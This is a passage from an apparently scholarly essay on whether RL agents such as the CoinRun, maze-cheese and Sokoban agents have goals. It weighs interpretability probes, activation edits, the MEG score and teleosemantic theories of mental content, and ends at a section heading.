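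The comparison between the helpers gives this conclusion some support. Both trained in the same kind of level for the same reward, and only the one with access to the screen learned to use the coin. But the evidence is indirect, because the helper without the screen was rewarded for getting coins, not for reporting what the features contain. Once it had found the ledge strategy, it had less to gain from information about the coin that was weak or mixed with other information. The features also come from late in the network, so earlier layers may detect the coin and later ones discard it. The two percentages in the bottom row leave open whether this helper could detect the coin. It asked for help about half as often with a coin present, which could mean that it received some information about the coin, or only that screens with coins tend to have ledges in different places.

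The original experiments also give a reason to doubt "not at all". Making the coin visible changed how often the agents hit it, which should not have happened if no information about the coin reached the actor. However, Trinh and colleagues trained their own agent, so it may differ from the original ones. To test this directly, researchers could train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's activity. Probes at every layer could detect whether there is a coin on the screen and where. Researchers could then edit any coin information the probes find and see if the agent's actions change.

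### Whether the agent failed to see the coin

If the network cannot detect a coin in the middle of a level, the agent may never have had a wrong goal. It may have been looking for the coin, failed to see it, and gone where coins had always been during training. Similarly, a person looking for their keys may miss them on the kitchen table and check the hook where they usually hang.

On the internal view, this reading is right only if a representation of the coin steered the actor during training and then failed to respond when the coin was elsewhere. The features that jbkjr and Langosco found fit this reading, since they depended on the coin's surroundings. Trinh and colleagues' conclusion does not support it. If the agent's features never represent the coin, even beside the wall where it lay in training, then the agent has no goal concerning coins, and faulty perception cannot explain why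 it failed to pursue one. But they drew that conclusion only from modified levels, so it may not hold for coins in their usual place.

The coin's position on the screen also matters. The agent is always in the centre, and Hilton and colleagues note that coins never appeared in the left half of the image in the original game. Training therefore gave the network no reason to detect coins behind the agent, so an agent that does not turn back for one could easily have failed to detect it. This explanation is less plausible for a coin ahead of the agent, because coins had appeared in the right half of the screen in every level the agent completed during training, though always near the end wall.

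An agent that can't see the coin can still meet Shah and colleagues' condition that a little tuning would be enough for it to do the intended task well. Suppose the network can't see coins in the middle of a level but could learn to in a few minutes of extra training, because the coin looks the same everywhere. The agent would then count as capable, and its run past the coin would count as goal misgeneralization, even though it lacked the ability to see the coin there.

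To measure how much tuning is needed, researchers could take an agent that runs past the coin, train it further with coins in random places, and compare the extra training time it needs with the time needed by an agent trained from scratch. The features that Trinh and colleagues examined seem to carry little information about the coin, so retraining only the last layer might not be enough. But longer retraining could build on the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found in an earlier layer of a similar network.

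The outcome would show whether CoinRun meets Shah and colleagues' definition, but not whether the agent had detected the coin it ran past. The agent could improve quickly either by learning to detect the coin or by learning to pursue a coin it already detected. For someone who thinks goals are internal, the question is which of these happened, and answering it would take the probes and edits.

### The maze agent

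The most detailed search for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents examined the mouse that looks for cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Alex Turner supervised the project. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns.

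The researchers first examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not simply ignore the cheese. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would get the cheese. Straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps the agent would have to take. They take this to mean that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, and they describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context.

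The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was, then replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the information they carry about where the cheese is.

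They also set just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

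These results are much stronger evidence than anything from CoinRun, because the edits show that a state inside the network affects where the agent goes. Reaching a chosen square in a maze also requires turns that a rule like "move towards the cheese" would get wrong, so the later layers must do something like finding a route. But the channels could be how the network detects cheese. An agent with the rule "go to cheese if it is near" would also need to detect cheese, and editing its detector would redirect it in the same way. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the activity associated with cheese often had the same effect as if the network had not detected the cheese.

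The channels also do not explain the failure, because they track the cheese, which is the intended goal, and the agent misgeneralizes by going to the corner. Mini and colleagues found no comparable channels for the corner. They did construct an activity pattern by comparing a maze with an altered copy whose reachable top right point was higher up. Adding this pattern made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. Subtraction should have had that effect if the pattern were the representation that normally takes the agent there. The corner may be a represented destination, or the agent may just tend to go up and right when nothing else attracts it.

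### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence of an agent working towards an outcome it represents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a model of the game or a planning procedure. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

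They trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Their combined predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

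The plans also developed over time. The network seemed to extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples it dropped a blocked route and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans decoded with the probes predicted its later actions more accurately.

To test whether the plans guided the agent, the researchers built levels with a short and a long way of doing the same thing. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the agent as never using the short way and as starting on the long one. They counted a change as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. The table compares changes derived from the trained probes with changes of similar size derived from random probes.

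| Layer edited | Long walk: trained probe | Long walk: random probe | Long push: trained probe | Long push: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An agent that only reacted to what it saw would not change its whole route when a few squares in its internal map were altered. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since much of it consists of selected examples.

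Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans its moves. The network stores future moves in particular channels, each of which represents one direction. The weights between these channels extend paths square by square from the boxes and from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path emerge. This process is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, because its preference for paths that end at targets may be built into the weights that extend them.

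The Sokoban results show that ordinary reward training can produce more than reactive rules, so the CoinRun agents' training does not by itself rule out a represented goal. But players do badly at Sokoban if they don't look ahead, and Bush and colleagues' agent has a memory and goes through three rounds of computation before each move. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had neither feature, and they could earn their reward by moving right and jumping in time. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more conventional image-processing network, so the demands of the game may matter more than the design of the network.

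The Sokoban agent, the clearest case of an internal goal, also pursues the goal its designers intended, so it is not an example of goal misgeneralization. There is little evidence for an internal goal in the best-known example of goal misgeneralization.

Researchers have begun to look for goals in language models too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a model navigating a grid and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's position. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identified components that encode the next sub-goal while a model writes a program. The encoding could make the model carry out the same sub-goal in another programming language, which requires a different sequence of words and symbols. This is good evidence that the encoding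 represents an outcome, because a stored series of actions would not transfer between languages.

### A classifier for goal-directedness

Finding a particular goal takes a lot of work, so Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they compare two ways a policy might have arisen. In the first, somebody picks a reward function that rewards only a few states and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. In the second, the reward function gives rewards everywhere. Sparse rewards require looking further ahead, so Xu and Rivera count a policy as more goal-directed if it looks like it came from the first method. If a classifier assigns this a probability of 0.8, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

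They also compared optimized and random policies in 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states each. The most useful clue for telling the policies apart was whether they ever chose to stay where they were, which optimized policies did less often. They then trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, with feedback either on every token (a word or part of a word) or on one random token per sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the two.

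The classifier reads internal activity, but it does not look for an internal goal representation. Xu and Rivera describe their definition as agnostic about an agent's internal structure. In the language models, the classifier detects a trace of how they were trained, and Xu and Rivera assume that this trace amounts to goal-directedness. The CoinRun agents trained on a sparse reward, which they received only for reaching the coin. A similar classifier might therefore classify them as goal-directed whether they had learned a destination or a habit of moving right.

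Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such classifier can succeed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, for instance when their units are in a different order. That makes raw weights a poor place to look for a goal. The Sokoban probes worked, and they read a network's activity while it was playing. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and a probe for one may be useless for another.

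### Whether a representation is a matter of interpretation

Critics argue that looking inside the network still relies on the observer's judgement, which it was supposed to replace with a fact, because the observer must interpret the network's activity instead of the agent's behaviour. Hilton and colleagues named their features by looking at example images, and they labelled one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) makes the same criticism of saliency maps, which show only which parts of an image affect an agent's output. A person then infers what object the agent might be responding to, using the agent's behaviour as a guide.

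Intervention experiments address much of this criticism. In the maze network, copying activity into 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere redirects the mouse far more often than copying it from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The Sokoban edits also outperformed random edits of the same size. A wrong interpretation would probably have failed these tests, and the tests don't depend on how one defines "goal".

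Whether an agent has a goal on the internal view depends on what counts as steering. A thermostat's dial stands for a temperature and controls the heating, and turning it redirects the thermostat much as the edit redirected the mouse. If having a goal only takes a state that stands for an outcome and steers action, a thermostat has one, while the far more complicated CoinRun agent may not. Supporters of the internal view can exclude the thermostat by requiring search, as Hubinger and colleagues do, but that might exclude the maze agent too. They could instead require that the state lead to the same outcome by many different routes. Researchers would have to observe the agent's behaviour to check that, so the internal view would no longer rest only on what is inside the network.

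Another difficulty, raised by Rajcic and Søgaard, is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether she knows it or not. In both cases, a complete description of what is inside the head would leave out something about where the mouse or the astronaut is going. The channels in the maze network are ambiguous in the same way. Editing them affects where the mouse goes, but they might stand for cheese, a yellow patch or the place to go next, which were all in the same spot in the mazes where the network trained.

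## The view that there is no objective fact about an agent's goal

Further experiments could narrow down what the cheese channels in the maze network represent, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that these experiments would reveal an objective fact about the mouse's goal. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The model consists of the actions, outcomes and possible goals that a researcher specifies before measuring.

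Dennett also ties goals to an observer's predictions, but he thinks how well those predictions work is an objective matter. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that several interpretations can each predict well in their own context, so we can't claim that a measure based on Dennett's idea detects a single underlying property. They mainly criticise MEG, the score that compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random guessing does. They argue against it with variations on the mouse that looks for cheese in a grid.

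### Mice, stones and black holes

The first variation is the grid without cheese, where MEG gives a wandering mouse a score of zero for pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every other policy gets zero there too, so the mouse could still be looking for cheese. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the score as a measure of evidence, since a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't prove there is none. In a CoinRun level with no coin, an agent that searched every ledge would get the same zero for "get the coin" as one that ran straight to the wall.

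Next, they replace the mouse with a stone. It cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially the best it could do to get cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect covers this case. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which measures what a system can do and then how much of that ability it uses towards a goal. This could separate a mouse that can't find cheese from one that doesn't try. The method helps less with the stone, which has no unused ability to measure.

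In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the proof may not apply here, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even though those states are all equally good. But MEG is still zero by definition if the supposed goal is only to end up in the hole, because every policy then does equally well and the best available prediction is a random guess. If the researcher also records how soon the mouse falls in, a mouse that heads straight for the hole can score above zero for the goal of falling in quickly. The score therefore depends on which outcomes the researcher records, a limitation that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

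### How finely to specify a goal

A more serious problem is how much detail to include in a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If we describe a goal as a list of conditions, how can we distinguish an agent that wants those conditions from one that wants the same conditions plus one more?

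MEG can sometimes do this. Suppose a mouse chooses one of four doors. In the first two rows below, one door leads to cheddar, one to brie and two to nothing. In the third row, two doors lead to cheddar and two to nothing.

| What the mouse does | Score for "get cheese" | Score for "get cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar, never the brie | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Takes cheddar half the time and brie half the time | 0.69 | 0.14 |
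| Takes cheddar when there is no other cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The wider goal predicts better in the second row, and no behaviour could separate the two goals in the third. The problem is the first row, where the narrower goal scores higher even though the mouse may want any cheese and go to the nearest door that has some. MacDermott and colleagues' cliff experiment had the same result. If the cheddar is always behind the same door, "get the cheddar behind this door" also scores 1.39, and so would a goal with further conditions that the mouse always happens to meet.

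Some goals differ only in how we write them down. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to sentences, which can differ in form but have the same meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They suggest that its meaning comes from the preferences over behaviour that the whole reward function expresses, so two functions that rank all behaviour the same way state the same goal. This doesn't settle whether an agent's goal is cheese or cheddar, because those goals rank behaviour differently once brie is available.

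Abel and Ho also describe a result that supports Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about formal models. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is at least one way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward function based only on the current state can express. If an agent's goal were such a division, a researcher who considered only these reward functions would either miss it or find a distorted version.

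### Two mice and the problem with probes

Rajcic and Søgaard's last case has two mice, A and B, in one grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe what the other decides, and they move at the same time, so each mouse's choice depends on the other's. The calculation behind MEG doesn't work with this loop, since it requires causes to run in one direction only. Competition makes the problem harder, because if A moves away from the cheese, B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

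A researcher could remove the loop by letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move, then score one mouse while treating the other as part of its surroundings. That would leave out how the second mouse might adapt if the first behaved differently, so MEG only partly handles this case. But a goal that is hard to measure may still exist, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept. The problem also doesn't arise in CoinRun, where one trained agent plays alone.

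Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the network avoids these difficulties. To train a probe that recognizes goal-directed systems, researchers need examples that someone has already judged to be goal-directed. Without an agreed definition, nobody can check whether the probe is right about a new system. An agent may also reach a goal without representing it. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself.

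This is a fair warning to anyone who searches the CoinRun network for a represented destination. It is a weaker objection to the Sokoban experiments, where researchers changed the agent's route as predicted by editing states in the network, whatever we call those states.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful tools if researchers make their assumptions explicit, though they would rather study agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence without naming a goal. Their argument from dependence on a model doesn't fully support their conclusion. An object's speed depends on a frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion once someone has specified the frame. Similarly, two researchers who apply MEG to the same policy with the same outcomes and goals should get the same score. This reply works less well against the problem of detail, because there may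 be no good reason to choose the frame with cheddar over the one with cheese.

### What the frog is aiming at

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades, using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The frog also snaps at other small, dark, moving things, such as a pellet from a BB gun. Some state in its brain connects what it sees to the snap. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if that state stands for a fly, but not if it stands for a small, dark, moving thing.

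Jerry Fodor, whose puzzle about frogs Belrose and Pope use to argue against precise goals, approached the problem by considering how mental states can be mistaken. On the simplest theory, a mental state stands for whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Since the paper caused the person's "cat" state, the theory implies that the state stands for "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person was right. The theory therefore cannot account for mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the theory produces contents joined by "or".

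Teleological theories use history to explain how a state can be in error. They hold that what a state stands for depends on the function that evolution or learning shaped it to perform, and a state can fail to perform its function. Fodor's puzzle is an objection to these theories, because when two things always occur together, history doesn't determine which one the state stands for.

In *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, Artiga (2011) says the most common reply is to distinguish the effects a trait was selected for from those that merely came along with it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is its function. This distinction doesn't work for frogs, because they got food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so the detecting and the eating both helped the trait survive.

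Philosophers who want a single answer therefore need a further rule:

- Fred Dretske held that a state stands for what it has the function of indicating. He saw that this leaves the content of very simple states open, and proposed that an animal must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. No fixed set of cues could then be what the state stands for. He later kept this condition only for content that explains behaviour.
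- Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. The frog's tongue could feed it only if there was food where it snapped, so the state stands for food. Critics reply that the food also had to be free of infection, and that no crow could be standing nearby, yet it seems absurd to include all this in what the frog sees.
- Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. It can't detect nutrition, so the state stands for a small, dark, moving thing. Her critics say that the same reasoning leads to the pattern of light on the frog's retina. She answers that the frog responds to the light only as a means of responding to the object, but they dispute whether this solves the problem.

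### What training history implies for CoinRun

A system trained by reinforcement learning also has a history of selection. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that this history can give the system goals, much as natural selection gives a heart its function. Researchers correct each of an image classifier's answers separately, whereas reinforcement learning credits earlier actions for later rewards, so the system learns to choose actions for what they lead to. Butlin thinks this makes such systems agents, even after training stops. By this standard, the CoinRun agent has a goal, while an image classifier that relies on a shortcut does not.

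The CoinRun agent's goal is harder to identify. Moving right took the agent to the end of the level, where it reached the coin, which brought the reward. Each of these steps helps explain why training strengthened the agent's habits, just as the detecting and the eating both help explain the frog's snap. Dretske, Millikan and Neander wrote mainly about states that describe the world, so their theories would have to be extended somewhat to cover an agent's goal, but the three would probably disagree about CoinRun too.

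| Theory | What the agent is after | Is running past the coin a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unclear, because in training "more level ahead" always meant "coin ahead" | Unclear |
| Millikan | The coin, because the habit paid off only when the agent reached it | Yes |
| Neander | Whatever its network responds to, such as open ground or the end wall | No, unless the network also responds to the coin |

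Millikan's theory gives the most definite answer. On her view, the agent has the goal its designers intended and fails to achieve it, like a frog that snaps at a pellet. There would then be an objective fact about the agent's goal, determined by its history. But this fact would be of little use to researchers who worry about goal misgeneralization, because they want to predict what the agent's behaviour will lead to, and an agent that is "after the coin" in this sense still runs past it.

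Butlin's view also implies that two networks could press the same buttons in every possible level while only one of them had a goal. Suppose someone trained a second network by supervised learning to copy the CoinRun agent's button presses. Butlin would say that this copy is not an agent, because its training was never sensitive to where the actions led. Some philosophers accept a stranger result, that an exact physical replica of a person, formed by chance, would have no beliefs or desires at first. Even if these views are right, a difference in history that never affects behaviour can't help us predict what a network will do.

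Training history would favour the coin as the agent's goal more clearly if the coin and the end of the level had sometimes been in different places, because only the coin would then have brought reward every time. But agents trained in such levels mostly stop running past the coin, so training history favours one goal most clearly in cases where the failure has largely disappeared.

### Several goals that rule out the same behaviour

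We may not need a single answer. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021), Bergman argues that the frog's state has no unique content, and that this does little harm. He compares the state to a vague word like "bald". Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but it would be wrong to use the word for a man with a full head of hair, and people communicate perfectly well with it.

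Bergman contrasts this with a problem raised by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Any record of how someone has used a word fits infinitely many rules for using it in future, so if meaning depended only on matching past use, a word could mean anything. The frog's case is much milder because there are only a few candidates, such as "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", and all of them exclude "BB pellet", since snapping at pellets never helped a frog to survive. Bergman also notes that experts disagree even about which answer a good theory should give, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. Others are still looking for one. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, by Artiga, proposes a new version of the teleological theory.

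Donald Davidson defended a similar position about human thought. He held that several interpretations of a person's words or thoughts can be equally good, and that this doesn't make the person's state of mind vague or unreal. Bergman goes further and suggests that the frog's state really has several contents at once.

The same reply works for CoinRun. In the corridor, the four descriptions that still fit the agent's behavior after the coin moved, from "reach cell 5" to the reflex, all predict that the agent won't stop at the coin or turn back. Anyone who needs the coin collected can rely on that prediction without choosing between the descriptions. They give different predictions in other altered corridors, but we can test them there. And "get to the left-hand end" is a bad description of the agent, which is hard to explain if goals depend only on who is describing the agent.

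This reply works only if the list of candidate goals is short. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits an agent's behaviour if we can assume the agent plans badly enough, which is closer to Kripke's problem than to vagueness. Training history can shorten the list, even though it doesn't pick out a single goal. If we consider only outcomes that helped the agent get reward, we can exclude the left-hand end, because reaching it never led to reward.

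Bergman expects fewer candidates for what a state stands for when a creature can learn and can use what it detects in many ways. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore small, dark, moving things after the pop of a BB gun. If the frog's state stood only for such things, learning would have made it worse at recognizing them, even though it got better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the state stood for flies or food all along, though Bergman acknowledges that learning might have changed what it stands for. The CoinRun agent is closer to the ordinary frog because it stops learning when its training ends, has no memory, and has only a few buttons to press. We should therefore expect several descriptions of its goal to remain equally good.

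## Experiments that separate the rival descriptions

Some of the remaining descriptions of the CoinRun agent predict different behaviour, and researchers have tested a few of them against each other. Langosco and colleagues gave the game an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent that aims for the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshoots. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it to the right every time, so the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3%.

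The actor moves right, while the critic learned to give its highest value estimate when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. However, a visible coin made no difference to the critic's estimate in the comparison of 950 images.

The test's one gap is that training never determined what the agent should do after reaching the wall, because the episode ended as soon as the agent took the coin beside it. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall once could do anything afterwards, including walking on.

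Learned heuristics explain the result most easily, since the ground beyond the wall looks much like the ground before it and the same rule applies. People who define a goal by how well it predicts behaviour can also explain the result by changing the goal from "get to the end of the level" to "get as far right as possible". As in the corridor, a wall the agent can pass doesn't distinguish that goal from a reflex. The result fits less well with the idea of an internal goal. Something in the network responds to the end of the level, because the critic's estimate rises there, but that response doesn't make the actor stop.

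### Coins collected by chance

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent the way Langosco and colleagues had, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right.

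With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the agent's score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference of 3.63 points is unlikely to be luck. But it may have nothing to do with the coin. The baseline policy runs into monsters and lava and never reaches the coins beyond them. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid such hazards and not get stuck.

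Langosco and colleagues' comparison of visible and invisible coins is a better control, because the agents were equally good at surviving in both conditions. The agents hit the visible coin slightly more often.

Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm called ACE to train an agent that does go for the coin. The agent first explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. ACE then generated two reward functions that fitted the training levels, which amounted to "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person chose between them by looking at two example images, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen one.

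| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin | Above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Agent trained on the average of both reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent trained on "get the coin" | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the standard agent had no practice in levels with moved coins. The agents' behavior in one level is more informative. The standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin, so the game allows an agent to turn round.

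The standard agent's small excess of 3.63 points is compatible with Trinh and colleagues' claim that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin, because better survival can explain it. The advantage that Langosco and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, but the coin could affect the agent's actions without being represented in the network. For example, a network that occasionally mistook the coin for an obstacle and jumped would also change its hit rate. Researchers could test this by replacing the coin with a harmless object of the same size. If agents hit that object equally often, the excess is not specific to coins. Until someone runs this test, the excess fits either a weak heuristic about coins or a mere disturbance, and it gives little support to the view that the agent has a goal concerning coins.

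### The detour test

If an agent has a goal, it should be willing to take detours and give up other things to reach it. Researchers can test this by blocking the direct route, so that the agent has to move away from the supposed goal to reach it. They can also place two objects that attract the agent in different directions, so that pursuing one delays or prevents reaching the other, and vary the distances to see how much the agent will give up for each.

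CoinRun is poorly suited to the first kind of test. In describing its levels, Cobbe and colleagues mention nothing that would force the character to double back on its way to the coin. They say the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps in a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, where several coins are scattered over platforms. They gave the agents in that variant a memory, which they considered necessary for exploring well. The random rightward policy's score also suggests that CoinRun doesn't require backtracking, since that policy never presses "left" and still got more than half of the randomly placed coins. If training never requires a move to the left, success in training can't show that the agent would make one to reach the end of the level.

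The maze in which the mouse runs to the upper right corner is more demanding. Langosco and colleagues generated their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares without backtracking. That route often leads left or down for a while, so a rule such as "go up or right whenever you can" would soon take the mouse into a dead end.

Following a wall would eventually get the agent to the corner even if it had no destination, but this agent is poorly suited to following walls. It has no memory, so the probabilities it gives each move depend only on the current picture. After walking into a dead end, it would have no rule for walking out again, unless the drawing of the mouse showed which way it had been heading. It could still escape by chance, because it picks its moves at random from those probabilities, but chance would rarely get it through a large maze.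 An agent that reliably reaches the corner must work out from the picture which way leads there.

Reaching the corner is therefore much stronger evidence of a goal than running right. It favours the predictive view, because "go to the corner" predicts turns that no simple directional rule would. It also makes it more likely that the agent represents a route internally, although the corner itself might be built into the weights and not appear as a separate state.

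Small mazes are less informative. In five-by-five mazes without dead ends, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent moving at random took 96 steps on average to reach one of two objects, while a trained agent took about 4. Some of their trained agents took only 38 steps when both objects were invisible. Those agents must have been able to search without a visible target, but the researchers don't know how.

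Peli and Alex, two members of the team that examined the maze network, ran something close to the second kind of detour test. They tested whether a simple set of goals could explain the agent's choices in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split.

Suppose the agent values the cheese at a and the corner at b, and discounts both by a factor γ for every step. If the cheese is m steps away and the corner n steps away, it should choose the cheese whenever

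aγᵐ > bγⁿ.

This condition depends only on the step counts m and n, so moving the cheese closer to the corner in straight-line distance should make no difference if those counts stay the same.

Always predicting that the agent would get the cheese was right in 71.4% of the mazes. The table compares this baseline with predictions that each use only one distance.

| Distance used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
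|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| Choice point to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Choice point to cheese, in steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in steps | 73.2% |
| Choice point to corner, in steps | 70.9% |

The best single predictor of the agent's behavior was a straight-line distance, which a discounting agent should ignore. Such an agent should consider the number of steps to the corner, but that number did not predict the agent's behavior by itself. Peli and Alex suggest that the cheese attracts the agent most strongly in mazes that resemble the training mazes, in which the cheese was always near the corner.

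However, the agent responds to the length of the route to the cheese, as an agent with a goal should, and not just to how close the cheese looks. When researchers edited mazes by hand to make the route longer while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became less likely to set off towards the cheese.

The statistics are rough because the distances are strongly correlated. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese did not reduce accuracy, so its influence is doubtful. Peli and Alex also describe a more elaborate set of goals that might fit. The agent would gain a little at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for sharing a square with the cheese, without knowing that taking the cheese ends the episode. They are sceptical of this explanation but say it deserves a fair test. For now, the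 experiment favours several heuristics whose influence depends on the context, at least over any simple pair of goals. Mini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from watching the agent. They had expected one goal for the corner and one for the cheese, and had at first dismissed the mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

### Agents that differ only in their random seed

If the training task alone determined an agent's goal, agents trained on the same task should have the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, and they tested each agent in 1,000 new levels.

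They first measured how often an agent steps on an object by accident. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80% of episodes.

In one experiment, 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line on a black background had to choose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This fits the explanation that agents differ in whether they detect yellow through the image's red channel, its green channel or both, a difference that appeared only when the test separated the two colours.

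The explanation is incomplete. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red color channel reveals the target. They expected these agents to make the same choices, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and the researchers can't explain why. One agent trained to reach red lines competently went for a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

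The predictive view can accommodate this by giving each agent its own goal, such as "reach whatever shows up in the green part of the image". Someone who thinks that goals are internal can also say that the networks really do differ in which detector steers the agent. The experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that training history determines what an agent pursues. Training rewarded all 100 agents for reaching the same yellow line, so their histories hardly differ in what brought reward, yet they pursue different things. The experiment also supports the worry that "colour" and "shape" are the researchers' categories, because neither word describes an agent that would go for a green line, a yellow gem or anything else with enough green in it.

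CoinRun agents, by contrast, all ran to the end of the level regardless of the seed. Researchers have to repeat the training to learn whether a result from one run holds for every other run or for only half of them.

### One score for each object

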